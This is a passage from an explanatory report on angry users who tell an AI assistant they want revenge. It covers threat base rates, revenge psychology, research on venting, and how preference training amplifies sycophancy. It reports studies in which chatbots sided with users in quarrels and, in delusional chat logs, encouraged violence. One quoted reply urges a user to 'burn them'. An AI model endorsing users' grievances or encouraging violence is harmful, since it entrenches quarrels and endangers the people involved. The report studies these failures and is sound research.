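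*Threats to public figures and association with approach* describes the current consensus as taking threats seriously. Some studies from the 1990s had suggested that people who threaten politicians or celebrities are no more likely to be violent than other troublesome letter-writers, or even less likely, but the paper describes this as a misreading of the evidence. It quotes Paul Mullen, who also worked on the Australian study, and his colleagues, who advise treating threats as promises and assuming that people mean to keep them, even though they don't keep all of them. The paper also warns about borrowing risk factors from another setting, because scales built to identify who would approach a celebrity failed when researchers tried them on people who had contacted members of Congress.

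The 44% therefore doesn't apply to people who tell an assistant that they want someone dead. In Victoria a threat counted as a crime only if it frightened the victim. Surveys suggest that only about 30% of people who receive frightening or distressing threats go to the police, and in the Australian cases the police had also brought charges and a court had convicted. None of this has happened with the woman's message. Her brother will never see it, and she may have written it to an assistant because it wouldn't reach him. If she asks for help wording a message that will terrify him, she is much more like the people in the Australian study, and an assistant should treat that request very differently.

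Her message is more like what Brucato's participants told their interviewers, though even that comparison is loose, because they were answering a clinician's questions and she wrote to an AI assistant unprompted. People may be either franker or more theatrical with an assistant because nobody is watching. The risk such users pose is probably small, but it will remain unknown until somebody follows a large group of them.

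### Working backwards from killers

Many people believe that violent fantasies lead to violence because killers so often turn out to have had them. *Psychological mechanisms of revenge and revenge ideations in family homicide* (Grobbink, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2025) is a study of pretrial reports by psychiatrists and psychologists on 20 people in the Netherlands who had killed or tried to kill a partner or child. Ten had acted out of revenge and ten for other reasons, such as a delusion that the child needed saving from the devil.

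In the comparison, the avengers typically felt abandoned, humiliated or disrespected. They had more personality problems and hardly any psychotic symptoms. Two had threatened their victims by text message or email but still denied having planned anything. Therapists may learn from the study what to ask an embittered patient whose wife is leaving him.

But the study can't show how often revenge fantasies lead to killing, and Grobbink and colleagues don't claim that it does. That would require counting everyone who had such fantasies and seeing how many of them killed. The 20 reports covered only people who had already attacked someone, so they left out anyone who had the same fantasies but harmed nobody. The researchers also defined revenge as behaviour that follows revenge fantasies, so all ten avengers were bound to have had them.

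Together, the two kinds of study show that fantasising about killing is too common to be strong evidence that someone will kill. Suppose that every killer has at some time had such a fantasy. In Kenrick and Sheets's sample, so had 68% of the students. A student in that 68% is then at most 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5, times as likely to kill someone as the average student, whose chance is tiny, so her chance is tiny too. A rarer sign, such as thinking about killing every day, could raise the estimate much more, but only if killers show it far more often than other people do.

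Reports about a single attack have the same limitation. After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada (see "When should a company tell the police?"), people could look back at what the attacker had typed, but they couldn't see how many other users had typed something similar and never attacked anyone.

### An illustrative calculation

A company with hundreds of millions of users has to decide what to do about rare events. The base rate matters for that decision. It is how common an outcome is in a whole group, before anyone knows anything about a particular member. The following example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

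Suppose that a million users voice a violent wish and that 10 of them will act on it. The company has an excellent detector, which catches 95% of the people who will act and wrongly flags only 1% of those who won't. On average it would sort the million like this:

| | Will act | Won't act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.6 |
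| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10,000 people, of whom 9 or 10 will act, so a flagged user has roughly a one in 1,050 chance of acting. It wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless users, but there are so many harmless users that this 1% far outnumbers the people who will act.

Making the detector more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all 10, a flagged user's chance of acting would still be about one in 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance to about one in 106. The result also depends heavily on the invented base rate. If 1,000 users were going to act instead of 10, about one in 12 flagged users would act.

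Warren and colleagues' results show how much the base rate matters. They combined mental disorder, substance abuse, a young age at first conviction and the absence of earlier convictions into a formula for predicting which people in their study would be violent. The formula flagged 67% of those who became violent and correctly cleared 71% of the others. It was far less accurate than the imaginary detector, yet 64% of the people it flagged went on to commit violence, because 44% of the whole group did. A tool with the same error rates would flag about 290,000 of the million users, and only one in 43,000 of those would act.

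A flag from the imaginary detector still makes a user about 95 times as likely to be dangerous, raising the chance that she will act from one in 100,000 to one in 1,050. That estimate can change with what else she writes. If she names a day and describes a weapon, the company has new evidence, and "Can an assistant tell venting from intent?" discusses how strong such evidence is. Human reviewers could also read the 10,000 flagged conversations. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, about one in 13 of the remaining users would be dangerous. That assumes the reviewers make different mistakes from the detector, which is optimistic because both read the same words.

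At odds of one in 1,050, the company should take a precaution with everyone flagged if its benefit in a real case is more than about 1,050 times the burden on each person. If the precaution works only one time in ten, the benefit when it works must be more than about 10,500 times the burden. Suppose the assistant adds a sentence asking whether the user and the person she is angry with are both safe tonight. If reading it takes ten seconds, 10,000 people will spend about 28 hours on it in total. Preventing one serious assault would easily justify that time.

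If police visited all 10,000 homes and only one visit in a hundred ended with somebody getting hurt, the visits would injure about 100 people in order to reach the 9 or 10 who were going to act. A less visible harm is that users would learn they can't say what they feel without an officer coming to the door. An assistant that refused to talk to any of the 10,000 would do less damage, but it would lose its chance to calm the few who are dangerous.

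A brief question about safety can help even users who would never attack anyone. Of the 613 people in the Australian study, 16 killed themselves during the ten years, almost as many as committed a homicide. *The duality of risk from threats* describes a larger group, in which researchers traced 757 people known to have threatened to kill someone else. Over the follow-up period, 11% of them died, more than half by suicide. All of these people had made threats, so the figures for angry users are surely lower. But an assistant can ask the woman whether she is safe without first deciding whether she is a danger to her brother.

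## Do people later stand by what they wanted in anger?

At breakfast the woman rereads the letter she asked for at one in the morning. She may no longer want her brother to lose everything. She may still want to hold him accountable for the house but regret writing to his employer. She may also still want everything she wanted when she asked for the letter.

If her wish has faded, an assistant that acted on her words helped with something she would not endorse on reflection. If she regrets only the letter, taking her at her word would have conflicted with serving her considered aims over the letter, but not over the house. If she confirms the wish, the two approaches agree, and her brother's claims are the only remaining obstacle. Nobody has followed a large group of angry users and counted how often each of these happens. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games played for a few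 dollars and from chat logs that usually end before the user learns what effect her message had.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

In *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) groups anger with hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug craving as "visceral factors". These states are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, and they change how much we want other things. Hunger makes food more attractive, for example, and anger does the same for aggression. The stronger the state, the more narrowly people focus on whatever would relieve it, on the present and on themselves.

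People underestimate how much anger affects them, an error that psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. They make this error when they are calm and predicting how they will behave when angry. They also make it while they are angry, so they expect to go on wanting what they want in the moment.

Loewenstein expresses the pull of a strong emotion by comparing two values. One, v_d, is the value a person thinks it is in her interest to place on an option. The other, v, is the value her behaviour implies. Both depend on the option (x), the strength of the emotion (a) and the delay before the option takes effect (t, where 0 means now):

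If a′ > a and v_d(x′, a′, 0) = v_d(x, a, 0), then v(x′, a′, 0) > v(x, a, 0)

Suppose the woman would judge a savage letter sent in fury and a firm letter sent in mild annoyance equally worthwhile. The formula predicts that she will be more drawn to the savage letter when furious than to the firm one when mildly annoyed. Loewenstein thinks this distortion nearly disappears when people plan for a later time, and that present emotions affect such plans only mildly. If he is right, an assistant could ask her at one in the morning whether she wants the letter to go out at noon, and her answer should be closer to what she considers wise.

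Loewenstein calls his propositions tentative, and he says they apply to anger but doesn't test this. Some of his best evidence concerns pain. In one study, most of the pregnant women said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, but most of those who said so changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before. The study is also a reason to hesitate before trusting every calm choice, because the women made theirs when they weren't in pain.

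It is no easier to judge a feeling's influence in hindsight. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that people who weren't tired underestimated how much tiredness had driven their own and other people's past behaviour. At breakfast the woman may blame her message on a cruel streak when it came mostly from anger. Her later judgement may deserve more authority for other reasons (see "The case for what the user would endorse on reflection"), but she doesn't necessarily understand her anger better once it has passed.

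### What waiting does

Economists study angry decisions with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so a player who turns down $2.50 out of $10 gives up that money to get revenge on the proposer.

In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely made some students angry with a film clip about a man fired by an arrogant boss, and others happy with an episode of *Friends*. The students then received an unfair offer. Of the angry students, 73% rejected it, compared with 40% of the happy ones, although the film had nothing to do with the offer.

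A short wait can reverse such decisions. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that fewer than 20% of players accepted a low offer when they had to answer at once, but 60% to 80% did after a delay of about ten minutes. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment in which a 24-hour wait reduced rejections when players stood to win lottery tickets for large prizes. But when they played for ordinary cash, they rejected unfair offers more often to begin with, and were still doing so a day later. Perhaps people reconsider mainly when they would lose a lot by taking revenge. The woman has little to lose from the letter tonight, so a day's delay might not change her mind.

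Andrade and Ariely also found that a decision made in anger can affect later choices after the anger has passed. After twenty minutes of looking at neutral pictures, the students who had seen the film about the boss were no angrier than the others. The students then switched roles and made offers themselves. The formerly angry students kept an average of $5.80 out of $10, and the formerly happy ones kept $6.50. The difference depended on whether a student had rejected the earlier offer. Those who had rejected it apparently concluded that they cared about fairness, and so made fairer offers.

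At breakfast, a woman's opinion of her angry letter is a better test of what she wants if she hasn't sent it, because she has less to justify.

### How people feel after punishing a cheat

People who want revenge usually expect it to make them feel better. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) tested this in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* with a four-player investment game. In each round, players could put money into a shared pot, which grew by 40% and was then divided equally among the four. The group earned the most if everyone paid in, but each player could earn more by keeping their own money.

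The other players in each student's game were really software. One of them urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped paying in. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. One group of students could fine her, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents she lost, and 14 of the 15 did. A second group never heard about fines. A third imagined fining her and predicted how they would feel. In a later game, the researchers added students who watched another player impose the fine.

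The students rated their mood on several scales, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 (worst) to 7 (best):

| Game and situation | Mood students predicted | Mood students felt |
|---|---|---|
| First game, could fine the cheat | 4.53 | 3.52 |
| First game, no fines | – | 4.79 |
| Later game, could fine the cheat | 4.43 | 3.74 |
| Later game, another player fined her | 4.39 | 4.33 |
| Later game, no fines | – | 4.58 |

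In both games, the students who could punish felt worse than those who couldn't, and worse than the forecasters had predicted. Ten minutes after the first game, they were also thinking about the cheat more than students who had never heard about fines (4.33 against 2.67 out of 7). Carlsmith and colleagues think this brooding kept the punishers' mood low, although the statistical support for that link was marginal.

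People may be even more wrong about how they will feel if they do nothing. The researchers asked 98 other students to read about the game and imagine playing it. These students expected a mood of 2.36 if nobody punished the cheat and 4.33 if they fined her themselves. The real players who had no chance to punish her scored well over 4. The comparison is rough because different people answered in different circumstances, but it suggests that the woman may overestimate how miserable she would be if she did nothing.

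A person can feel worse after taking revenge and still stand by it, so these experiments are better evidence about mood than about endorsement. All 15 students who could punish in the first game said they would have felt worse without the chance. In the later game, the students who could punish thought on average that it would have made little difference if someone else had done the punishing.

They also don't show what happens when an assistant refuses to help. The students in the comparison group never knew they could have punished the cheat, whereas the woman knows she can write to the employer and might brood over a letter she didn't send.

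### When revenge does satisfy

The cheat in these games never replied, which may be one reason fining her was so unsatisfying. *When does revenge taste sweet?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a 2009 study by Mario Gollwitzer and Markus Denzler in which taking revenge quietened people's aggressive thoughts only if the offender showed that he understood why he was being punished. His suffering alone wasn't enough. The article also cites Arlene Stillwell and colleagues (2008), who found that people who had been provoked felt angrier if they didn't take revenge.

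Some of the conflict between these findings and Carlsmith's may exist because the researchers measured different things. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* argues that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour even as it makes people feel worse. The woman might have no wish to continue the quarrel but still be unhappy about how she ended it.

The psychologist Michael McCullough (2015) writes in *What Does Revenge Want?* that successful revenge can be as exhilarating as winning the Super Bowl. He thinks its purpose is deterrence. On that view, the woman could reasonably be satisfied if her brother never cheated a relative again, however she felt afterward.

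If she wants her brother to understand what he did, a letter to his employer is a poor way to achieve that. He could lose his job and conclude only that she is vindictive. A letter to him, explaining what he did and what she lost because of it, would at least give him a chance to admit it. But he might answer that she imagined it all, leaving her without the house or the satisfaction of hearing him admit it.

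### Regret in conversations with Claude

The evidence closest to the woman's situation comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had models classify the conversations and summarise what groups of them had in common.

They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Since a chat seldom reveals what a user values, they mostly rated the potential for it. For example, a user who repeatedly asks what to say to her boyfriend and accepts each script word for word could end up acting against her values, even if every message turns out well.

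Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The models flagged signs that a user had actually acted against her values, such as an expression of regret, in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600.

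One group of about 50 conversations resembles the savage letter. Users sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. Some recipients blocked the users, and some family conflicts got worse. The summary gives typical remarks, not exact quotations, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

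These users seem to have regretted the words or tactics they used, which they complained weren't their own. The summary doesn't suggest that they had stopped caring about the quarrel or the relationship. The woman could likewise regret how she worded her letter and still want the house.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, but they approved much less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. This is consistent with people liking a ready-made message until they see what it does, but the study compared different conversations and didn't ask the same person before and after acting. The section "What does training on user approval teach a model?" covers the consequences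 for training.

Users who came to believe something false with Claude's help still gave above-average ratings, and most kept the belief. If an assistant falsely persuaded the woman that her brother had been plotting for years, she might say she still wanted revenge at breakfast, and again a month later, because she still believed in the plot.

The study has very little evidence about users who never came back. The models examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same chat and expressed it. A woman who sent the letter and lost her brother would look the same in the data as one who sent it and was glad, if neither returned to the chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably lower bounds.

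These figures also don't show what share of people who send such messages regret it. The 0.018% rate is about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. That would be 1% of the messages if users sent 27,000 of them, or half if they sent 540, but the study didn't count the messages sent. It also didn't single out angry ones. It excluded users who showed malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think Claude should empower them, so it leaves out some of the people who most clearly wanted to hurt someone. Anthropic could learn more by asking consenting users a week later, and again after a few months, whether they sent the message and whether they would send it again.

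### How the wish changes

Psychologists who have followed people after someone hurt them have generally found that ill will fades with time, but less so in people who keep going over what happened. In the last of its three longitudinal studies, *Rumination, emotion, and forgiveness* found that more brooding tended to precede less forgiveness. The evidence that more forgiveness preceded less brooding was less consistent. A wish may therefore last because someone keeps brooding, so its persistence alone doesn't prove that she has thought it through. The section "Does a sympathetic reply calm anger or strengthen it?" covers whether an assistant can make the brooding worse.

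Sometimes what people wanted in anger turns into a different wish. In *But Thanks to God, I Learned to Forgive Them*, Girish (2026) gave 14 Muslim women students in Kerala, aged 19 to 27, the same drawing task used in Girish and Lev-Wiesel's study of Indian adults. One wrote that she wanted the man who had wronged her to die. Another wanted the people who had made hurtful comments to go through the same thing and understand the pain, and a third wanted a rival to hand over a trophy. Some hoped to succeed and prove others wrong, and a few drew violence but wrote about achievement. The woman quoted in the title wrote that she was now happy, working on herself and on things she loved, and that she would never want any child to go through what she had. She had forgiven the people involved without deciding that what they did was acceptable.

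Girish surveyed the women only once, though, and says the study can't show whether revenge fantasies fade, intensify or change over the long term. The woman who had learned to forgive was describing her own past, which people tend to misjudge once they are calm. Others may have softened their answers because their families or religion disapprove of revenge. With only fourteen students, the study also can't show how common any of these changes is.

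However, several of the women wanted something besides someone else's suffering, such as recognition or a trophy, and they could keep wanting it after their anger passed. The woman with the brother will probably still want the house in the morning, so an assistant could start work on her claim to it tonight and leave the letter to his employer as a draft.

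## Does a sympathetic reply calm anger or strengthen it?

How the assistant answers the woman at one in the morning may affect whether she is still furious at breakfast. A sympathetic reply might calm her because she feels heard. It might also keep her thinking about her brother for another hour, or make her certain of things she had only suspected.

Psychologists know a fair amount about what angry people shouldn't do on their own, less about what a listener should say to them, and very little about what an AI assistant should say. The evidence suggests that taking an angry person's side is more likely to prolong the quarrel than comforting her is.

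### Letting anger out

Many people believe that anger builds up like steam and that letting it out is healthy, an idea psychologists call catharsis. Brad Bushman tested this on 600 students in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). Each wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with very low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The comment supposedly came from another student, who didn't exist.

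One group then hit a punching bag while looking at a photo of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. A second group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. A third group sat quietly for two minutes. On a scale from 15 to 75, anger averaged 29.8 in the first group, 27.3 in the second and 26.3 in the third. The students also played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise. Those who had thought about the critic gave louder and longer blasts than those who had sat quietly, and the fitness group fell in between.

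The differences were small, about 0.3 standard deviations between the first group and the third, but in the opposite direction to what catharsis predicts. Exertion doesn't explain them, because the students thinking about fitness hit the bag more often than those thinking about the critic. The more likely cause is rumination, repeatedly going over a grievance or a bad mood.

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by about 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that increase arousal, such as running or hitting a bag, made almost no difference on average (0.02). Jogging was the activity most likely to make anger worse, according to ScienceAlert's *Venting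 Doesn't Reduce Anger, But Something Else Does, Says Study*. The calming activities worked on digital platforms as well as with a therapist, so an assistant could reasonably offer the woman a breathing exercise along with the help she asked for.

But that headline is too broad if venting includes telling someone about your day. Kjærvik and Bushman reviewed activities that change the body's arousal and left out therapies that work on how people think, because earlier reviews had already found those effective against anger. Unlike a punching bag, a listener can also ask what happened or suggest that the critic was having a bad week.

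Bushman describes an experiment that is closer to typing out a grievance. Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) angered students with a story about an unfair professor, then had them write for 20 minutes. Students who wrote about themselves and their feelings ended up angrier than students who wrote about things like the layout of the local post office. The woman is also writing about her feelings, but unlike the students, she will get a reply.

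### When somebody answers

A sympathetic reply can make anger worse. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose published a study of co-rumination in the friendships of girls and boys. In co-rumination, two people keep returning to a problem and to how bad it feels. As Chi and colleagues explain, the listener can be warm and attentive and still keep the other person's attention on what hurts, or confirm their bleakest interpretation of it. For example, a friend who calls every evening to ask "What has he done now?" may be kind and still strengthen the anger.

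Chi and colleagues cite work by Vy Tran and colleagues (2023) showing that the emotional effects of venting depend on the response people get. Some listeners help by offering another way of seeing what happened. Psychologists call this reappraisal and have found that it reduces negative feelings when people manage to do it. But Srinivasan's argument about apt anger implies that a woman whose brother really did rob her may not need another way of seeing it.

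### Venting to a chatbot

In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people to vent in two ways, a week apart. According to SMU's *When No One's Around to Listen*, the participants were undergraduates who each recalled a frustrating experience with another person. In one session they talked about it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and in the other they typed their reflections into a Word document. Anger, frustration and fear fell more with the chatbot. Sadness and stress didn't differ reliably between the two, and the students felt no less lonely and no better supported after using the chatbot than after writing alone.

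This is the most direct evidence that an AI reply can calm anger, but the comparison may make the chatbot look more effective than it is. If writing about a grievance alone can keep people angry, as it did for Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema's students, almost any reply might do better. The researchers also measured feelings just after each session, not what participants later did about the person who had frustrated them.

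A second experiment, *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people need to believe a human is listening. All 279 participants vented and received similar AI-written replies, but some thought a person had written them. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in both groups. Since everyone vented, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from venting and how much would have happened anyway.

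A chatbot may not need to say much. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* reports an experiment in which users rated a chatbot that only asked questions about a stressful event about as highly as one that also gave advice or emotional support, and possibly higher. The advice was rather general, which may be why it added so little. Still, an assistant could ask the woman what happened before offering an opinion.

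### What agreement does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people think and intend after an AI system takes their side. They first measured how often this happens. Across 11 models, AI replies endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human replies did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

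In three experiments, 2,405 Americans got AI replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. In two, they imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In the third, they recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an endorsing reply than after a critical one.

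| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, the situation closest to the woman's, but still substantial for one short conversation. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

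Tone made no reliable difference to either rating, and a cool, machine-like reply that took the participant's side had as much effect as a friendly one. Making an assistant less warm therefore won't solve the problem, and an assistant can apparently be warm without causing it if it doesn't also endorse what the user did. Separating warmth from endorsement may be harder during training, because *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that making a model warmer can also make it agree more (see "What does training on user approval teach a model?").

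Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism and had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of each gap arose because endorsement hardened people and how much because criticism softened them. They report that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement, so an assistant that tries to stay out of the quarrel by not saying who was right may still seem to side with the user.

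In the imagined quarrels, the participants were also in the wrong, at least according to Reddit users. If the woman's brother did cheat her, becoming surer that she is right makes her more accurate, and she may have nothing to apologise for. With only her side of the story, an assistant can't determine whether agreeing with her would correct her doubts or entrench a mistake.

None of these experiments measured anger, and Hu and colleagues' first experiment didn't measure intentions. A reply could calm the woman and harden her position at the same time. If the assistant agreed that her brother was a thief, she might feel calmer that night and have no doubts about his guilt the next morning.

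### Separating comfort from agreement

Chi and colleagues scored comfort and agreement separately in GPT-5.6's replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half of them venting and half asking for advice. They left out posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to work out from the content what the writer wanted. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

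Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

- Soothing includes saying that a feeling makes sense, calming the person down and affirming her worth.
- Reframing includes offering another explanation, explaining the psychology of a reaction and disagreeing about who is to blame.
- Endorsing includes stating the user's guesses about other people's motives as fact, joining in her blame and raising the emotional temperature.

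Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies and each reframing behaviour in at least 68%, while the endorsing behaviours appeared in 19% to 40%. Users who vented received more soothing and more endorsing than users who sought advice (see "What an angry message to an assistant may mean"). But across all the replies, the scores for soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). More comforting replies were hardly any more likely to take the writer's side, so the model could evidently do one without the other.

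The instruction about whom to imitate changed the mixture. These are the changes from the replies with no special instructions, in standard deviations:

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The assistant offered more comfort in both roles, but it agreed more as a friend and less as a therapist. This gap in agreement was 0.19 standard deviations wider for venting posts. An assistant is therefore most likely to agree with a user who tells it to "talk to me like a friend" and then complains about her brother.

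Friend replies showed more agreement than therapist replies, mostly in what they said rather than in their emotional tone. They stated guesses about other people as fact 13 percentage points more often and joined in the blame 7 points more often, but they were no more likely to heighten the emotion. A reply can calmly present a guess such as "He clearly doesn't respect you" as fact.

Perhaps for that reason, ordinary readers often missed the endorsement. Two raters with counselling training scored 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults without that training read replies from the same set. Both raters found an endorsing behaviour in 30 instances, but a majority of the ordinary readers spotted it in only 18 of these, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The readers rarely saw an endorsing behaviour where both raters had found none, judging 86%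 of those cases correctly. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsing. Their agreement was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.80 for soothing. So the 60% covers the clearer cases, and the raters disagreed about others. Some disagreement seems unavoidable, because whether a reply states a guess as fact depends on how much the user has already shown to be true.

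Chi and colleagues did not measure how these replies affect people. They scored only the first reply to each post, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies. The readers were judging answers to a stranger's problem, and someone in the middle of a quarrel might be worse at noticing agreement, or might want it. To learn which kind of reply calms people, researchers would need to give angry users comfort with or without agreement, then measure their anger that night and what they did the following week. Chi and colleagues call for this kind of research.

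### When the user talks about violence

All of this research involved fairly ordinary grievances. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers much more extreme conversations. It analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Every history contained signs of delusion, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

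A model searched the histories for messages in which users expressed thoughts of violence against others, and two researchers checked its findings by hand, which left 82 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind these messages in about 60% of cases but discouraged violence in only 17%. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and a chart, but in 17% according to the text of its results. The latter figure may be a mistake, since it matches the one for discouraging violence.

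In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first. It told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him, "as retribution incarnate."

Neither figure is an estimate of how chatbots usually respond to violent talk. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already appeared in news stories. The 82 messages could have come from only a few of these users. The study also can't show that a reply made anyone more violent, because it had no comparison group of similar users who received different replies.

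Acknowledging a feeling doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Moore and colleagues note that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, but warn that indulging the fantasy may make things worse. An assistant that says "I understand why you're so angry" still has to decide what to say next, and with users who voiced such thoughts, it far too rarely went on to discourage violence.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 article on delusions and chatbots, suggests that feeling understood may itself lead people to accept what a chatbot tells them, whatever the chatbot is validating. If so, comfort carries some risk even without agreement, because it makes any later agreement more persuasive. The article offers this as a possible mechanism in delusions, but the worry is also plausible for a lonely person who talks to an assistant every night, though less so for someone using one for the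 first time.

### Two replies to the woman

Here is a reply that validates the woman's feelings:

"Most people would be furious if they believed their own brother had cheated them out of their mother's house, so it's no wonder you're awake. I've only heard your side, so I can't say what he did or why, but I can help you put your case to his employer. What makes you think he cheated you, and what would you like the employer to do?"

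This one agrees with her account:

"You have every right to be furious. He clearly planned this for months, and he did it because he has never cared about you or your mother. A man like that deserves to lose everything, and his boss should know who he really is."

Both replies are sympathetic, and she might well prefer the second. Its first sentence is harmless because it is about her anger. But the next sentence states as fact that her brother planned the cheating for months and never cared about their mother. She said that he cheated her, but the assistant invented the rest. By Chi and colleagues' standards, the last sentence is also strong endorsement, because it moves from condemning what he did to condemning his character.

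In the first reply, the assistant says that it has heard only one side, because she might otherwise take its silence about her brother as agreement. Saying so once is enough, because if the assistant repeated it in every message, she would reasonably conclude that it didn't believe her.

The assistant shouldn't withhold agreement forever, either. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be right when someone has treated the user unfairly. Suppose she answers that she has an email in which her brother admits telling their mother she was signing an insurance form. The assistant could then say, "If he wrote that, he deceived her, and that was wrong." It would be judging only what the email shows, without guessing how long he had planned the deception or what he feels about his family.

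The replies also affect what goes into the letter. The first reply gives the woman two questions to answer, and her answers would give the employer something to check. The second gives her a new accusation, that her brother planned it for months. She may put it in the letter, forgetting that it came from the assistant, and she would have no evidence for it if he objected.

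## What does training on user approval teach a model?

Suppose a company shows many angry users two replies like the ones above, one that validates the user's feelings and one that takes the user's side, and 65% prefer the second. In the example below, an assistant trained on those choices ends up taking users' sides almost always, rather than the roughly 65% of the time we might expect.

### How training magnifies a preference

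Preference learning usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It connects people's choices between two replies to a reward for each reply:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

- A and B are two replies to the same message.
- r_A and r_B are their rewards, the scores that a reward model gives them.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.
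- P is the probability that a person picks A.

The right-hand side is a logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. If 65% of angry users prefer the side-taking reply, its reward advantage is the natural logarithm of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 0.62.

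The developers then train the assistant to write replies with higher rewards. They also penalise it for moving far from the model they started with, partly because a reward model can give high scores to text that nobody would want. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the behaviour that ideal training of this kind would produce. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual version of preference learning.) This "tilted" policy is:

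π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

- x is the user's message and y is a possible reply.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that reply.
- π*(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives it.
- r(x, y) is the reply's reward.
- β (beta) is the penalty weight. A small β lets training change the model a lot.
- Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

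Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a weight of 0.1 here is a β of 10 in their paper.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of the two replies. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the side-taking reply by e^(0.62/0.1), which is about 490. The model then gives that reply 99.8% of the time. If the company asks the same users a week later and only 40% still prefer it, its reward advantage is −0.41, and training on the later judgement has the opposite result:

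| When users judge | Prefer the side-taking reply | Its reward advantage | Trained model gives it, β = 1 | Trained model gives it, β = 0.1 |
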